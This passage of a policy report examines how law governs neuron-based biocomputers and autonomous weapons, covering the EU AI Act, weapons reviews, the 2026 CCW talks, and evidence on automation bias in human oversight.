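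Hard limits work when a simple rule can separate dangerous outputs from acceptable ones. A maximum dose prevents an overdose, though it won't help a patient whose pump gives too little. In the custody example, hold and release are both lawful outputs, and a fixed limit can't determine which is right for the person in the cell. A weapon that may fire only inside a marked area can still fire at the wrong person there. Hard limits are therefore a good reason to allow some tissue-guided navigation without a person approving every turn, but a poor reason to let tissue choose whom to attack or detain.

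### Differences of kind and of degree

A difference between living tissue and silicon is one of degree if better engineering could gradually narrow it, and one of kind if closing it would take an ability that nobody has for living tissue, such as saving a trained network.

| Point | Artificial network on digital hardware | Neural culture | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading its state | Every value is readable, but hard to interpret | A small sample of the firing | Degree |
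| Copying | Exact copies | No known way to copy what it has learned | Kind |
| Restoring | Developer reloads a saved version | The earlier version is gone | Kind |
| Drift | Developer can stop the learning | Change never fully stops | Kind, though the rate is a matter of degree |
| Variation | Training runs differ, copies don't | Every culture differs | Degree |
| Death | Hardware fails, the program survives | The learning dies with the cells | Degree for lifespan, kind for the loss |

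The differences in kind between living tissue and silicon have little to do with life itself. Talavera and Ulmann note that analogue electronic networks may also be impossible to separate from their hardware, because each circuit has its own small variations. An artificial network that keeps learning in use would also drift, although its owner could still save and restore it. The control argument therefore supports restricting any machine whose tested version nobody can preserve, and today's neural cultures are a clear example.

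How strict that restriction should be depends on how fast the cultures drift. If a culture's failure rate stayed within a narrow range for weeks, and others from the same batch behaved alike, the lack of a copy would matter much less. Researchers could test this by training a batch of cultures on one task, fixing the software and recording every failure over several weeks, including those of cultures that never learn. Regulators already routinely accept living products that vary within known limits.

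## Do existing rules cover these systems, or is a special rule needed?

Most rules on dangerous machines apply whether the machines compute with silicon or living cells. In the European Union, a biocomputer that helped the police decide whom to detain would fall under the same law as a silicon computer, and the laws of war bind an army that uses a drone steered by neurons. The largest gaps concern military use, because the EU's AI law does not cover it and no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. A few rules, however, cover chips but not living cells.

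### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers any "machine-based system" that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition count biological or organic systems as machine-based so long as they provide computational capacity. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But a manufacturer would struggle to convince that court that neurons aren't a machine, because a culture can't compute anything for a user without its chip, encoder and decoder, which are machines on any reading.

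The requirement to infer shouldn't be much of an obstacle either. The Commission excludes basic data processing and software that only follows human-written rules. A culture that has learned from feedback which move to make does more than that. If the tissue contributes little and a trained decoder mainly determines the output, the decoder is itself a product of machine learning.

The Act does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It could therefore cover a smell-seeking drone flown by a gas company but not the same drone flown by an army.

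The Act's main duties, such as risk management, logging, accuracy and human oversight, apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. They were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but legislators have postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

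| Use | Likely treatment under the AI Act | Start of high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| Army drone steered by neurons | Outside the Act | None |
| Gas company's leak-finding drone | High-risk if it is a safety component of the gas supply | 2 December 2027 |
| Custody computer that predicts reoffending | High-risk; the Act already bans such predictions if they rest solely on profiling or personality traits | 2 December 2027 |
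| Implanted pump run by a chip | High-risk as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Implanted pump run by living neurons | Probably not a medical device in EU law, so possibly not high-risk | Unclear |
| Car that controls its own braking | Vehicle-approval law applies in place of most of the Act | Depends on vehicle rules |

The difference between the two pumps comes from a cross-reference. The AI Act classes medical products as high-risk by referring to the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which generally excludes products that contain living human cells. Regulators might treat a neuron-run pump as a medicine instead, and medicines aren't on the Act's list. The pump would still need approval, but its maker might avoid the Act's duties on logging and oversight. This gap looks accidental, since probably nobody drafted either law with neural computers in mind, and one added sentence could close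 it.

Providers of tissue-based systems would also have trouble meeting the Act's rules on change. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. If the system keeps learning in use, its provider can avoid reassessment only for changes it determined in advance and documented. Nobody can specify in advance how a culture will drift, so the provider might have to repeat the assessment again and again, or show that the drift stays within a documented range. A provider of an artificial network can avoid the problem by freezing the weights.

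### Legal reviews of new weapons

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article doesn't mention any specific technology, so a weapon steered by neurons needs a review like any other. Reviewers would have to assess, for instance, whether the weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians reliably enough.

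States carry out these reviews themselves and don't have to publish them. Several military powers, including the United States, India and Israel, haven't joined the protocol. The US Defense Department reviews weapons under its own policy, and its Directive 3000.09 adds requirements for autonomous ones. Türkiye, also outside the protocol, stated for the record in September 2026 that each state would conduct reviews in line with its own obligations, according to a machine-generated United Nations transcript.

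Reviewing a tissue-guided drone raises two practical difficulties. First, O-Circuit doesn't fund a weapon, so a government lawyer could reasonably wait until someone proposes to arm the drone. Second, every culture differs and dies within months, so a review of one would be weak evidence about the next. Reviewers would have to approve a method for making and testing cultures, with limits on how much the cultures may vary.

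### Would the ban on biological weapons apply?

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 could be read as already banning weapons steered by living neurons. Its parties may not develop or keep "microbial or other biological agents" of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, or equipment designed to use such agents in armed conflict. Neurons are biological, and those grown to steer a weapon have no obvious peaceful purpose.

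But the convention doesn't define "agent", and people usually take it to mean something that harms the victim's body through infection or poisoning. In 1969 the UN General Assembly described biological agents of warfare as organisms that are intended to cause disease or death and whose effects depend on multiplying in the person, animal or plant attacked. The neurons in a drone never touch the victim, and the harm comes from whatever the drone carries. Militaries use dogs and dolphins to find mines, and states don't treat those animals as biological weapons.

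The convention therefore probably doesn't cover cells used as a controller. Its parties could agree on a wider interpretation at a review conference, but they would have to explain why it forbids using a dish of neurons this way when it allows using a dog's brain.

### The gap in tissue law

British law on human tissue does not cover computers made from it. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics explains that the Human Tissue Act 2004 does not apply to anything made from human cells outside the body, including neural organoids. By the same reasoning, it does not apply to flat cultures. Parliament passed the Act to improve consent after scandals over retained organs, and had no reason to consider organoids in 2004.

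Other British rules cover the collection and storage of stem cells. Once a laboratory has turned those cells into neurons, no regulator is clearly responsible for them, and local institutions make most decisions with little guidance. Hank Greely of Stanford describes a similar gap in an interview with Lius, in *Human Neural Organoid Research Needs Better Regulation*. He says review boards exist for research on people and on animals, but organoids are neither.

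If Parliament closed the gap, a regulator could check consent and inspect laboratories. But it could stop a police force from connecting a tissue culture to a cell door only if it also had power over how the tissue is used.

### What the weapons experts agreed

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. The convention has separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. At the December 2021 review conference, a majority wanted to negotiate new rules. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel primarily responsible for preventing those negotiations.

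In 2023 the parties gave a group of governmental experts the narrower task of formulating the elements of an instrument by consensus, without deciding whether it would be a treaty. The group met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an intermediate draft from December, characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as at least one weapon working together with "technological components" so that the whole can find a target, choose it and attack it while no human operator intervenes in those steps. A system still counts if a person set the target's parameters beforehand or uses the system only to destroy objects.

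The draft doesn't define "technological components". The electrode chip and the decoder are clearly technological, though, so a government would gain little by claiming that neurons are biology and not technology. The experts also wrote that humanitarian law, the international law governing armed conflict, applies "regardless of the technology used".

By the last day of talks, 4 September 2026, the wording had changed. In den Bosch told delegates that the characterisation now depended on what a system "is capable of". According to the same United Nations transcript, the group had considered proposals based on a system's primary function or the purpose of its design, but had not adopted them. The focus on capability helps with neural tissue, because a company couldn't avoid being covered by describing its processor as a research tool or a navigation aid. The O-Circuit drone would still fall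 outside the characterisation because it can't engage a target, but it would probably be covered if someone armed it and let the system choose whom to attack.

The group adopted its report by consensus that night. Besides the characterisation, the report covers humanitarian law, human control and judgement, measures to reduce risk, and accountability. Its adoption doesn't create new legal duties. Türkiye said so before joining the consensus, and added that it did not want the work to lead to a binding instrument.

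States agreed on a weakened text. A week later, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed, according to the machine transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the text, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

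Two of the lost provisions would have mattered for tissue. The December draft called for legal review of modifications that significantly affect how a weapon picks targets. It also called on states to ensure that a system can't significantly change its own mission parameters without human involvement, for example through real-time machine learning. France listed both as missing from the final report, and the United States said the group had needed more time to agree on when and how to review modifications. A neural culture changes even if no one modifies it. This is one of the main differences between tissue and silicon, and a treaty without such provisions would be weakest in addressing it.

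### Who wanted a treaty in November 2026

States meeting in Geneva to prepare for the November review conference disagreed about what to do with the report. Austria, South Africa, Switzerland and Panama wanted to negotiate an instrument. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions or bans and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. The United States asked for several more years of expert work, with more sessions and perhaps specialised subgroups. According to the United Nations transcript, India also wanted deliberations to continue and warned against rules that impede legitimate research or stigmatise emerging technologies.

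Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations before the conference. The proposal failed, and after overnight talks the conference agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to WFTV's Associated Press report *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", the conference president, Julien Thöni, said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

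The experts will continue to work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028. In 2028 they are due to recommend its legal form, which may be a binding protocol, according to the Turkish news outlet Anews.

The number of states in favour depends on what counts as support. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) reports that 130 states supported binding rules in principle and that more than 95 spoke in favour of a treaty at the conference. In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states that were ready to start negotiating, of which 70 were parties to the convention, or about 55% of its membership.

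News reports name the United States and Russia as the main opponents of binding rules, and The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) adds Israel. It also reports that several formal meetings were cancelled that week because of Russian objections over procedure.

Article 8 of the convention allows talks to start without consensus. Any party can propose a protocol in writing, and if a majority of at least 65 parties agrees, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to all states. The 70 parties that Human Rights Watch counted would be enough if they all supported this route. Any resulting treaty would bind only the states that joined it.

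### What the Red Cross wants to prohibit

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for humanitarian law, regretted the lack of a negotiating mandate. According to Anews, it again called for a binding instrument that would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrict all others. Its main worry is that users of such a weapon likely "will not know who or what will be struck", or when and where (*A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, 2026).

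Neither prohibition mentions what a weapon is made of, but both could apply to weapons that use neural tissue. A ban on weapons that target people would cover a neuron-guided weapon aimed at soldiers, even one that never made a mistake.

Whether the ban on unpredictable weapons would cover a weapon controlled by a tissue culture depends on what has to be predictable. In its 2021 position, the ICRC said people must be able to sufficiently understand, predict and explain a weapon's effects. A culture's firing is hard to predict, but the weapon's effects might be predictable enough if conventional electronics confined it to a stretch of sea containing only one enemy ship. In a town, where the culture's output would determine who dies, using a culture whose responses drift would be very hard to defend. The December draft similarly prohibits using a system if its effects in an attack "cannot be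 anticipated and limited".

### The case for a special ban now

The campaigner who wants to confine biocomputers to research argues that prevention is easier than reform. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in 1980. Society can easily steer a new technology before its effects are known, but by the time they are clear, the technology is hard to change.

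Probably the best reason to single out tissue is that campaigners might get states to accept a narrow ban, after more than a decade of talks in which they have kept refusing a broad one. A ban on neural tissue in weapons would ask armies to give up something they don't yet have, whereas a general treaty would restrict systems that some of them are already using. The CCW's parties took a similar early step in 1995, when they adopted the protocol on blinding lasers before such weapons were in general use.

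They probably would not accept it, though. The United States is funding O-Circuit and could block a tissue ban in the CCW as easily as a general one. The laser protocol is also a less helpful model than it seems. It bans lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, which defines the weapon by its effect on people, while a tissue ban would define a weapon by what it contains.

That difference matters when contractors look for substitutes. They could respond to a ban on human neurons by using animal ones, and to a ban on all neural tissue by going back to silicon. The switch to silicon would make a person in the weapon's path safer only if silicon was more reliable.

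Treating human tissue differently from software is probably justified for now, mainly because engineers can save and restore the version of a program they tested but can't yet do the same with a living culture. But a legislator could write that reason into a general law that barred any machine from choosing whom to attack or detain unless its operator could show that it still behaved like the version that passed its tests. Present cultures would fail that condition, and so would software that rewrote itself in the field. If researchers later learned to keep cultures stable, the restriction would stop applying to them without a change in the law.

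### The case for one rule for every material

A person jailed for a weekend because of a computer's mistake loses the same two days whether the computer uses neurons or a chip. This is the basic reason for a substrate-neutral rule, which applies to what a system does, regardless of what it is made of. Few if any authors seem to have defended such a rule with neural tissue in mind, but the treaties that Human Rights Watch and the ICRC want take this form, and so does most of the AI Act.

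Under a neutral rule, judges wouldn't need to determine whether a flat culture is an organoid, how many neurons a chip holds, or which part of a machine made the decision. The *Doom* demonstration suggests how hard that last question can be. If a ban covered only tissue, a manufacturer could claim that its decoder made the decision and the neurons only passed signals along. That claim would be irrelevant under a neutral rule, because the machine acted without a person either way.

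Defenders of a special rule can point out that generally worded rules sometimes fail to cover unusual machines, as with the implanted pump. Testing methods can also unintentionally favour silicon if they apply the result from one copy to all the others. A neutral law would therefore need technical standards written for tissue, covering at least how long a test result remains valid and what happens when a culture dies.

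Nor would a neutral rule settle whether donors consented or whether tissue might suffer, so those questions need rules of their own.

The most serious objection to relying on general rules is delay. States are refusing a general treaty on autonomous weapons, partly because it would cover weapons they want. The objection is weaker for civilian uses, at least in the EU, where general rules already exist and the duties for high-risk systems have set start dates.

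### The case for waiting

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics considers it premature and disproportionate to legislate on neural organoids now. It describes them as models of the brain or its parts, not actual brains, and finds that they lack the biological complexity that might indicate a capacity for sentience. It prefers guidance and record-keeping, and wants the need for legislation kept under review because the science is moving fast.

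People who favour waiting also point to what medicine could lose. Researchers have used joined organoids to study Timothy syndrome, a rare genetic disorder that affects the heart and nervous system. They saw neurons migrating abnormally and found a drug that restored the normal pattern. The drug is now in animal safety tests ahead of clinical trials. Nobody can watch this migration in the womb, so the work would have been very difficult without organoids.

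But Nuffield asked whether the tissue needs protection, and its answer doesn't settle whether people need protection from a machine the tissue controls. A ban on autonomous use in weapons or detention also wouldn't stop anyone from growing organoids to test a drug.

A badly written ban might hinder low-stakes research. If a law restricted "autonomous neural systems" without specifying the stakes, it would cover the experiment in which mouse organoids balanced a simulated pole, since nobody approved each push of the cart. Cell banks and insurers might also refuse to deal with anything that looked like biocomputing, even though drug researchers use the same machines. Lawmakers can avoid both problems if they define the banned use by the serious harm it can cause and leave the supply of cells and equipment alone.

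Legislators have some reason to consult the public before acting. The bioethicist John Evans surveyed nearly 5,000 Americans in 2021, and 38% believed that a neural organoid could share the thoughts of the person who donated the cells, Lius reports. Greely thinks this has no scientific plausibility. A parliament that legislated in alarm could regulate an imaginary danger, but the survey is also a reason to start explaining the real dangers soon.

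Present systems are so weak that a narrow ban would have almost no drawbacks or benefits today. Whether to act now or wait therefore depends mostly on how fast lawmakers could respond if the technology improved. A national parliament can pass a law on police custody within a year or so, and the EU could correct the pump problem the next time it amends the Act. For these uses, waiting is fairly safe as long as someone monitors the field.

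A weapons treaty takes much longer. The experts' recommendation is due in 2028, and states would then have to adopt a protocol and ratify it. The protocol on blinding lasers took nearly three years to enter into force after its adoption. On that schedule, a new protocol could hardly bind anyone before about 2031, some three years after O-Circuit's first official drone test. A government that wanted a safeguard sooner could use its own weapons reviews to reject any weapon whose tested version it can't preserve, whether or not the processor is alive.

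## What is meaningful human oversight, and how well do overseers perform?

Oversight is meaningful if a person understands what the machine is doing, can change the outcome in time and answers for the result. The official standards in Europe and the United States include much of this, but the UN weapons experts' text may leave room for "control" by something other than a person. Overseers can also perform poorly under good rules. In experiments, people often accept a machine's mistakes even when they would have avoided them on their own.

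### From a slogan to a set of conditions

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on weapons reviews, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the weapons debate. In *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), the group asked Britain to require such control over every individual attack.

The word "meaningful" was meant to rule out token involvement. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explain in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, is not in control. They call for predictable technology, accurate information for the user, a chance to intervene in time, and accountability.

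Article 36 still held this view in 2024, when its *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* supported counting a weapon as autonomous if it needs "only nominal human input after activation".

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, turned the slogan into a philosophical account with two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
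- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do and understands their own responsibility for its effects.

Suppose the law lets police hold someone only to protect a witness. A custody computer that holds people because of their postcode fails the tracking condition, even if an officer signs off on the detention. It fails the tracing condition if the officer assumes the engineers have vouched for the output while the engineers assume the officer checks it.

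Neither condition requires anyone to watch the machine while it works. A well-designed automatic brake could meet both, which seems right. A weapon that chooses its own targets could perhaps meet both too, and many campaigners would reject that. Tracking is also hard to verify, because a system can pass every test for the wrong reasons.

Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) look at the overseer instead. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, they propose four conditions, which the custody officer can illustrate:

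1. **Causal power.** The officer can release the person, and the computer can't undo that.
2. **Access to the facts.** The officer sees the file and knows when the computer tends to be wrong.
3. **Self-control.** The officer isn't too exhausted or frightened to act on a decision.
4. **Fitting intentions.** The officer wants to get the decision right, and not just to finish the shift.

An inspector could check the first two fairly easily by trying the override and looking at the screen. Rosters give some evidence about the third. Intentions are the hardest to check. A police force could undermine them without breaking any technical rule by rewarding officers for never overruling the computer.

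### Three official standards

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers high-risk civilian systems, is the most specific about the individual overseer. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

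The US military standard sets looser requirements for the human overseer and stricter ones for approval. Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012, rewrote it in January 2023, and may have changed it since.

"Appropriate" has no fixed meaning. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer: U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* explains that human judgment here means broader involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. A commander who chooses the area, the hours and the type of target before launch may therefore comply without seeing the target the weapon selects.

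Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. Some systems are exempt, including certain supervised weapons that defend bases and vehicles against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

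One clause requires a weapon to go through testing and evaluation again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning. Neural tissue changes constantly, so the clause would cause the same trouble for it as the AI Act's rules on modification.

The third standard is the non-binding text that the CCW's expert group adopted in September 2026. According to the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, the text requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and lists measures for exercising them (United Nations transcript).

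The draft that states received in July was quite detailed about those measures. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) picks out four:

- a responsible chain of command, so that a human can assess whether an attack is lawful and ethical;
- limits on targets, time, area and the number of engagements;
- an assurance that only a human can change the weapon's targets and mission parameters;
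- a way to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC warned states not to lose this level of detail. States still dropped some of it, including, according to France, the safeguard on mission parameters. On the last afternoon of the talks, according to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye was still explaining how it interpreted a clause on such parameters, which suggests that states dropped the safeguard in the final hours. Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted text also left out ethical considerations and all references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The United States had sought flexibility on how people exercise judgment, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

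| Question | EU AI Act | US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | CCW experts' work (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who oversees? | Natural persons | Commanders and operators | Judgment must be human; "control" stands without the adjective |
| When? | While the system is in use | Mainly in design, approval and planning; operators may supervise | Before or during an attack; states disagree on how much must stay possible after launch |
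| What must they understand? | The system's capacities, limits and output | An interface that trained operators can readily follow | The weapon's use and expected effects |
| Can they stop it? | Yes, with a stop button or similar | Operators need clear ways to switch functions off | Yes in the July draft |
| Who checks beforehand? | Usually the provider, sometimes an outside body | Senior officials, twice, plus lawyers | Each state, through its own legal review |

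Article 14 comes closest to meeting the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out, because it gives the overseer power and information. But it sets no minimum time for a decision, so a police force could appoint a competent, trained and authorised officer and still send that officer 200 files an hour. The American approval process would catch some problems that no officer can see on a screen, but it depends on officials whose reasoning the public rarely learns.

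### Does a decision before launch count as control?

The hardest dispute in Geneva was about time. During the last week of talks, In den Bosch proposed that humans could exercise control "directly or indirectly, provided they determine" that an attack will comply with the law. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-generated transcript, records the reactions.

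Pakistan objected to the word "provided" because it would let a state substitute prediction for control. A state could meet the requirement by predicting in good faith that an attack would be lawful, even if it could not restrain the weapon afterwards. Pakistan also distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is the ability to act. A careful commander may still have no means of stopping the weapon.

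Norway pointed out that a judgment made before activation is sometimes, but not always, enough. The law requires constant care during an attack, so a commander may have to reassess when circumstances change. Norway wanted people to remain able to act on their judgments throughout the weapon's operation.

Singapore thought this was impossible in practice. An air-defence system may have only seconds to intercept an incoming missile, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. Israel went further and argued that the law of war doesn't require a human determination for each use. It preferred "control and human judgment" to the older "human judgment and control", because the older phrase could suggest continuous supervision.

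Norway replied to Singapore that keeping the capacity to act is not the same as constant control, and that it matters only when the law calls for a judgment. The ICRC similarly held that people must control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, which doesn't always require direct control of the weapon.

Singapore is right about missiles, but when nobody can intervene after launch, control depends entirely on the limits set beforehand. Those limits are only as good as the commander's forecast of what the weapon will do within them. Predictability and reliability matter most in these cases, yet states removed those words. A forecast about a neural culture might be out of date by the time of the attack.

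A cap on the number of engagements would limit the damage from one bad forecast without requiring constant supervision. After a set number of strikes, the weapon would have to wait until a person renewed its authorisation. Norway and Nigeria both asked to restore a cap that the chair had removed.

### Human neurons are not a human overseer

Where the law requires human involvement, a manufacturer could try to exploit the word "human" by arguing that a processor made of living human neurons already puts a human in the loop. Nobody appears to have argued this seriously. If the argument succeeded, the machine would satisfy the rule on human control. It might also fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, since the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS covers weapons that act "without intervention by a human operator".

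The argument fails because an overseer has to do three things that the neurons can't:

- **Understand the task.** The culture receives only pulses, and it has no access to whether they stand for a ball, an odour or a person in a cell.
- **Refuse it.** A culture that stops firing hasn't objected to anything, and the decoder may issue a command anyway.
- **Answer for it.** Nobody can question the cells about their reasons, make them pay compensation or put them on trial.

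The tissue could meet at most the first of the four conditions for effective oversight, causal power. Sentience wouldn't change this, since a mouse can suffer but can't approve an arrest. The donor can't serve as the overseer either, because the donor hasn't seen the case file and may not know that the machine exists.

Some legal wording already excludes the neurons, while other wording relies on the reader's good sense.

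| Text | Key words | Does it exclude neurons as overseers? | Useful addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | "natural persons" | Yes | None |
| US Directive 3000.09 | "commanders and operators"; it defines an operator as a person | Yes, when read as a whole | "By a person" after "human judgment" |
| CCW draft definition of December 2025 | "human operator" | Probably, but it doesn't define "human" | "Natural person" |
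| CCW text of September 2026 | "control and human judgment" | Not clearly for control | "Human" before "control", and a definition |
| Proposed treaties on "meaningful human control" | "human" | Probably | A definition |

The September wording is weak even for machines that contain no neurons. Pakistan warned that if only judgment is called human, readers may conclude that "a machine could control itself". Human Rights Watch had likewise asked states to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Greece was content with the new word order because the draft went on to explain that humans exercise the control. Britain preferred it, arguing that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that keep a weapon lawful.

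Britain's point is reasonable, since a geographic limit in software is also a control. But a person sets that limit, and a text can include technical controls while still making clear who is in charge of them. The experts' work already includes the principle that accountability can't pass to machines, which Peru called a major achievement in another United Nations transcript. A lawyer for the manufacturer might argue that this principle doesn't cover tissue, because tissue isn't a machine.

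One sentence would close both gaps: *"Human" means a natural person, and living human cells or tissue outside a person's body do not count as a human, an operator or a user.* The phrase "outside a person's body" keeps the rule from disqualifying an officer with a tissue transplant.

The sentence is worth including because governments review their own weapons, usually in secret, so a misreading of the treaty might never come before a judge. A court would probably reach the same result without it, since people don't ordinarily call a dish of cells an operator, and treaty law requires judges to give words their ordinary meaning in the light of the treaty's purpose.

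### How often do overseers catch mistakes?

The research on overseers concerns conventional software, but the officer's position would be much the same with a neural culture behind the screen.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students perform a simplified flying task in a laboratory. All the students had working gauges, and some also had an automated aid. When the aid failed to report a problem, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave advice that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

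Experts do better, though not always by much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers deliberately gave wrong suggestions for 12 of the 40 test scans.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
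|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The supposed system was right in 28 of the 40 test scans, or 70%. When the figures are weighted accordingly, the very experienced radiologists got about 71% right and the inexperienced ones about 62%. So the very experienced radiologists were barely more accurate than the system alone, and the inexperienced ones were less accurate. But the system's error rate was artificially high, and the radiologists had first seen ten scans with only correct suggestions, which probably encouraged trust.

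A little algebra shows why adding a person can backfire. Suppose a custody computer gives the wrong answer in a share $e$ of cases. The officer reverses a share $c$ of the wrong answers, but also reverses a share $f$ of the right ones. The final error rate is

$$E = e(1-c) + (1-e)f$$

The officer improves on the computer only if $ec > (1-e)f$, where $e$ is the computer's error rate, $c$ is the share of its errors the officer catches, and $f$ is the share of its correct answers the officer wrongly overrules. If the computer is wrong in 5% of cases and the officer catches half of those errors, the officer can wrongly overrule no more than about 2.6% of the correct answers. A more accurate computer is harder to improve on, and if it is wrong in only 1% of cases, the limit drops to about 0.5%. The formula counts all errors equally, but a society may reasonably care more about wrongful detention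 than wrongful release.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments covering many tasks. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. This second gap was modest, at −0.23 on a standard scale on which 0.2 counts as small (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

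On this evidence, a person should usually improve on today's neural cultures, because most adults would easily beat them at the task. This would get harder as the cultures got better.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2025) analyses a randomised trial outside the laboratory, in which a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, received an algorithm's risk assessment in some bail cases and not in others. The assessments didn't significantly improve the judge's decisions on cash bail. But the algorithm alone would generally have made worse decisions than the judge, so in this setting accuracy, as well as accountability, is a reason to keep a person in charge.

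Overseers are less dependable when the fault is a bias spread over many cases. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) tested about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany on hiring and lending decisions. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) found that 528 participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI or an unbiased one. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured the same group in up to 90% of cases. An officer who sees one file at a time would have little chance of noticing such a pattern.

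Time pressure makes human oversight of weapons harder. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait mistook a returning British Tornado jet for an enemy missile. The crew had a working veto and about a minute to decide whether to use it. They fired, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's accident summary on the Tornado (2004) lists the crew's training among the causes, since it had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

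### Training, workload and better screens

Training has had mixed results as a remedy for automation bias. Skitka and colleagues reported in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000) that teaching people about the bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but no better at noticing problems that the machine had failed to report. This is a problem for Article 14, which relies partly on overseers' awareness of the bias.

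The same experiment found that two-person crews did no better than individuals. For certain remote biometric identifications, the AI Act requires two people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate checks may work better than a shared screen because the second person can't rely on the first, but the crew result is a reason to test the rule before extending it to custody or weapons.

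General AI training may not be enough either. In the 2025 preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave six cases to diagnose to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each taken 20 hours of AI training. Doctors who saw sound AI advice scored 84.9% on average, and those whose advice contained errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped, but it didn't fully protect the doctors from bad advice.

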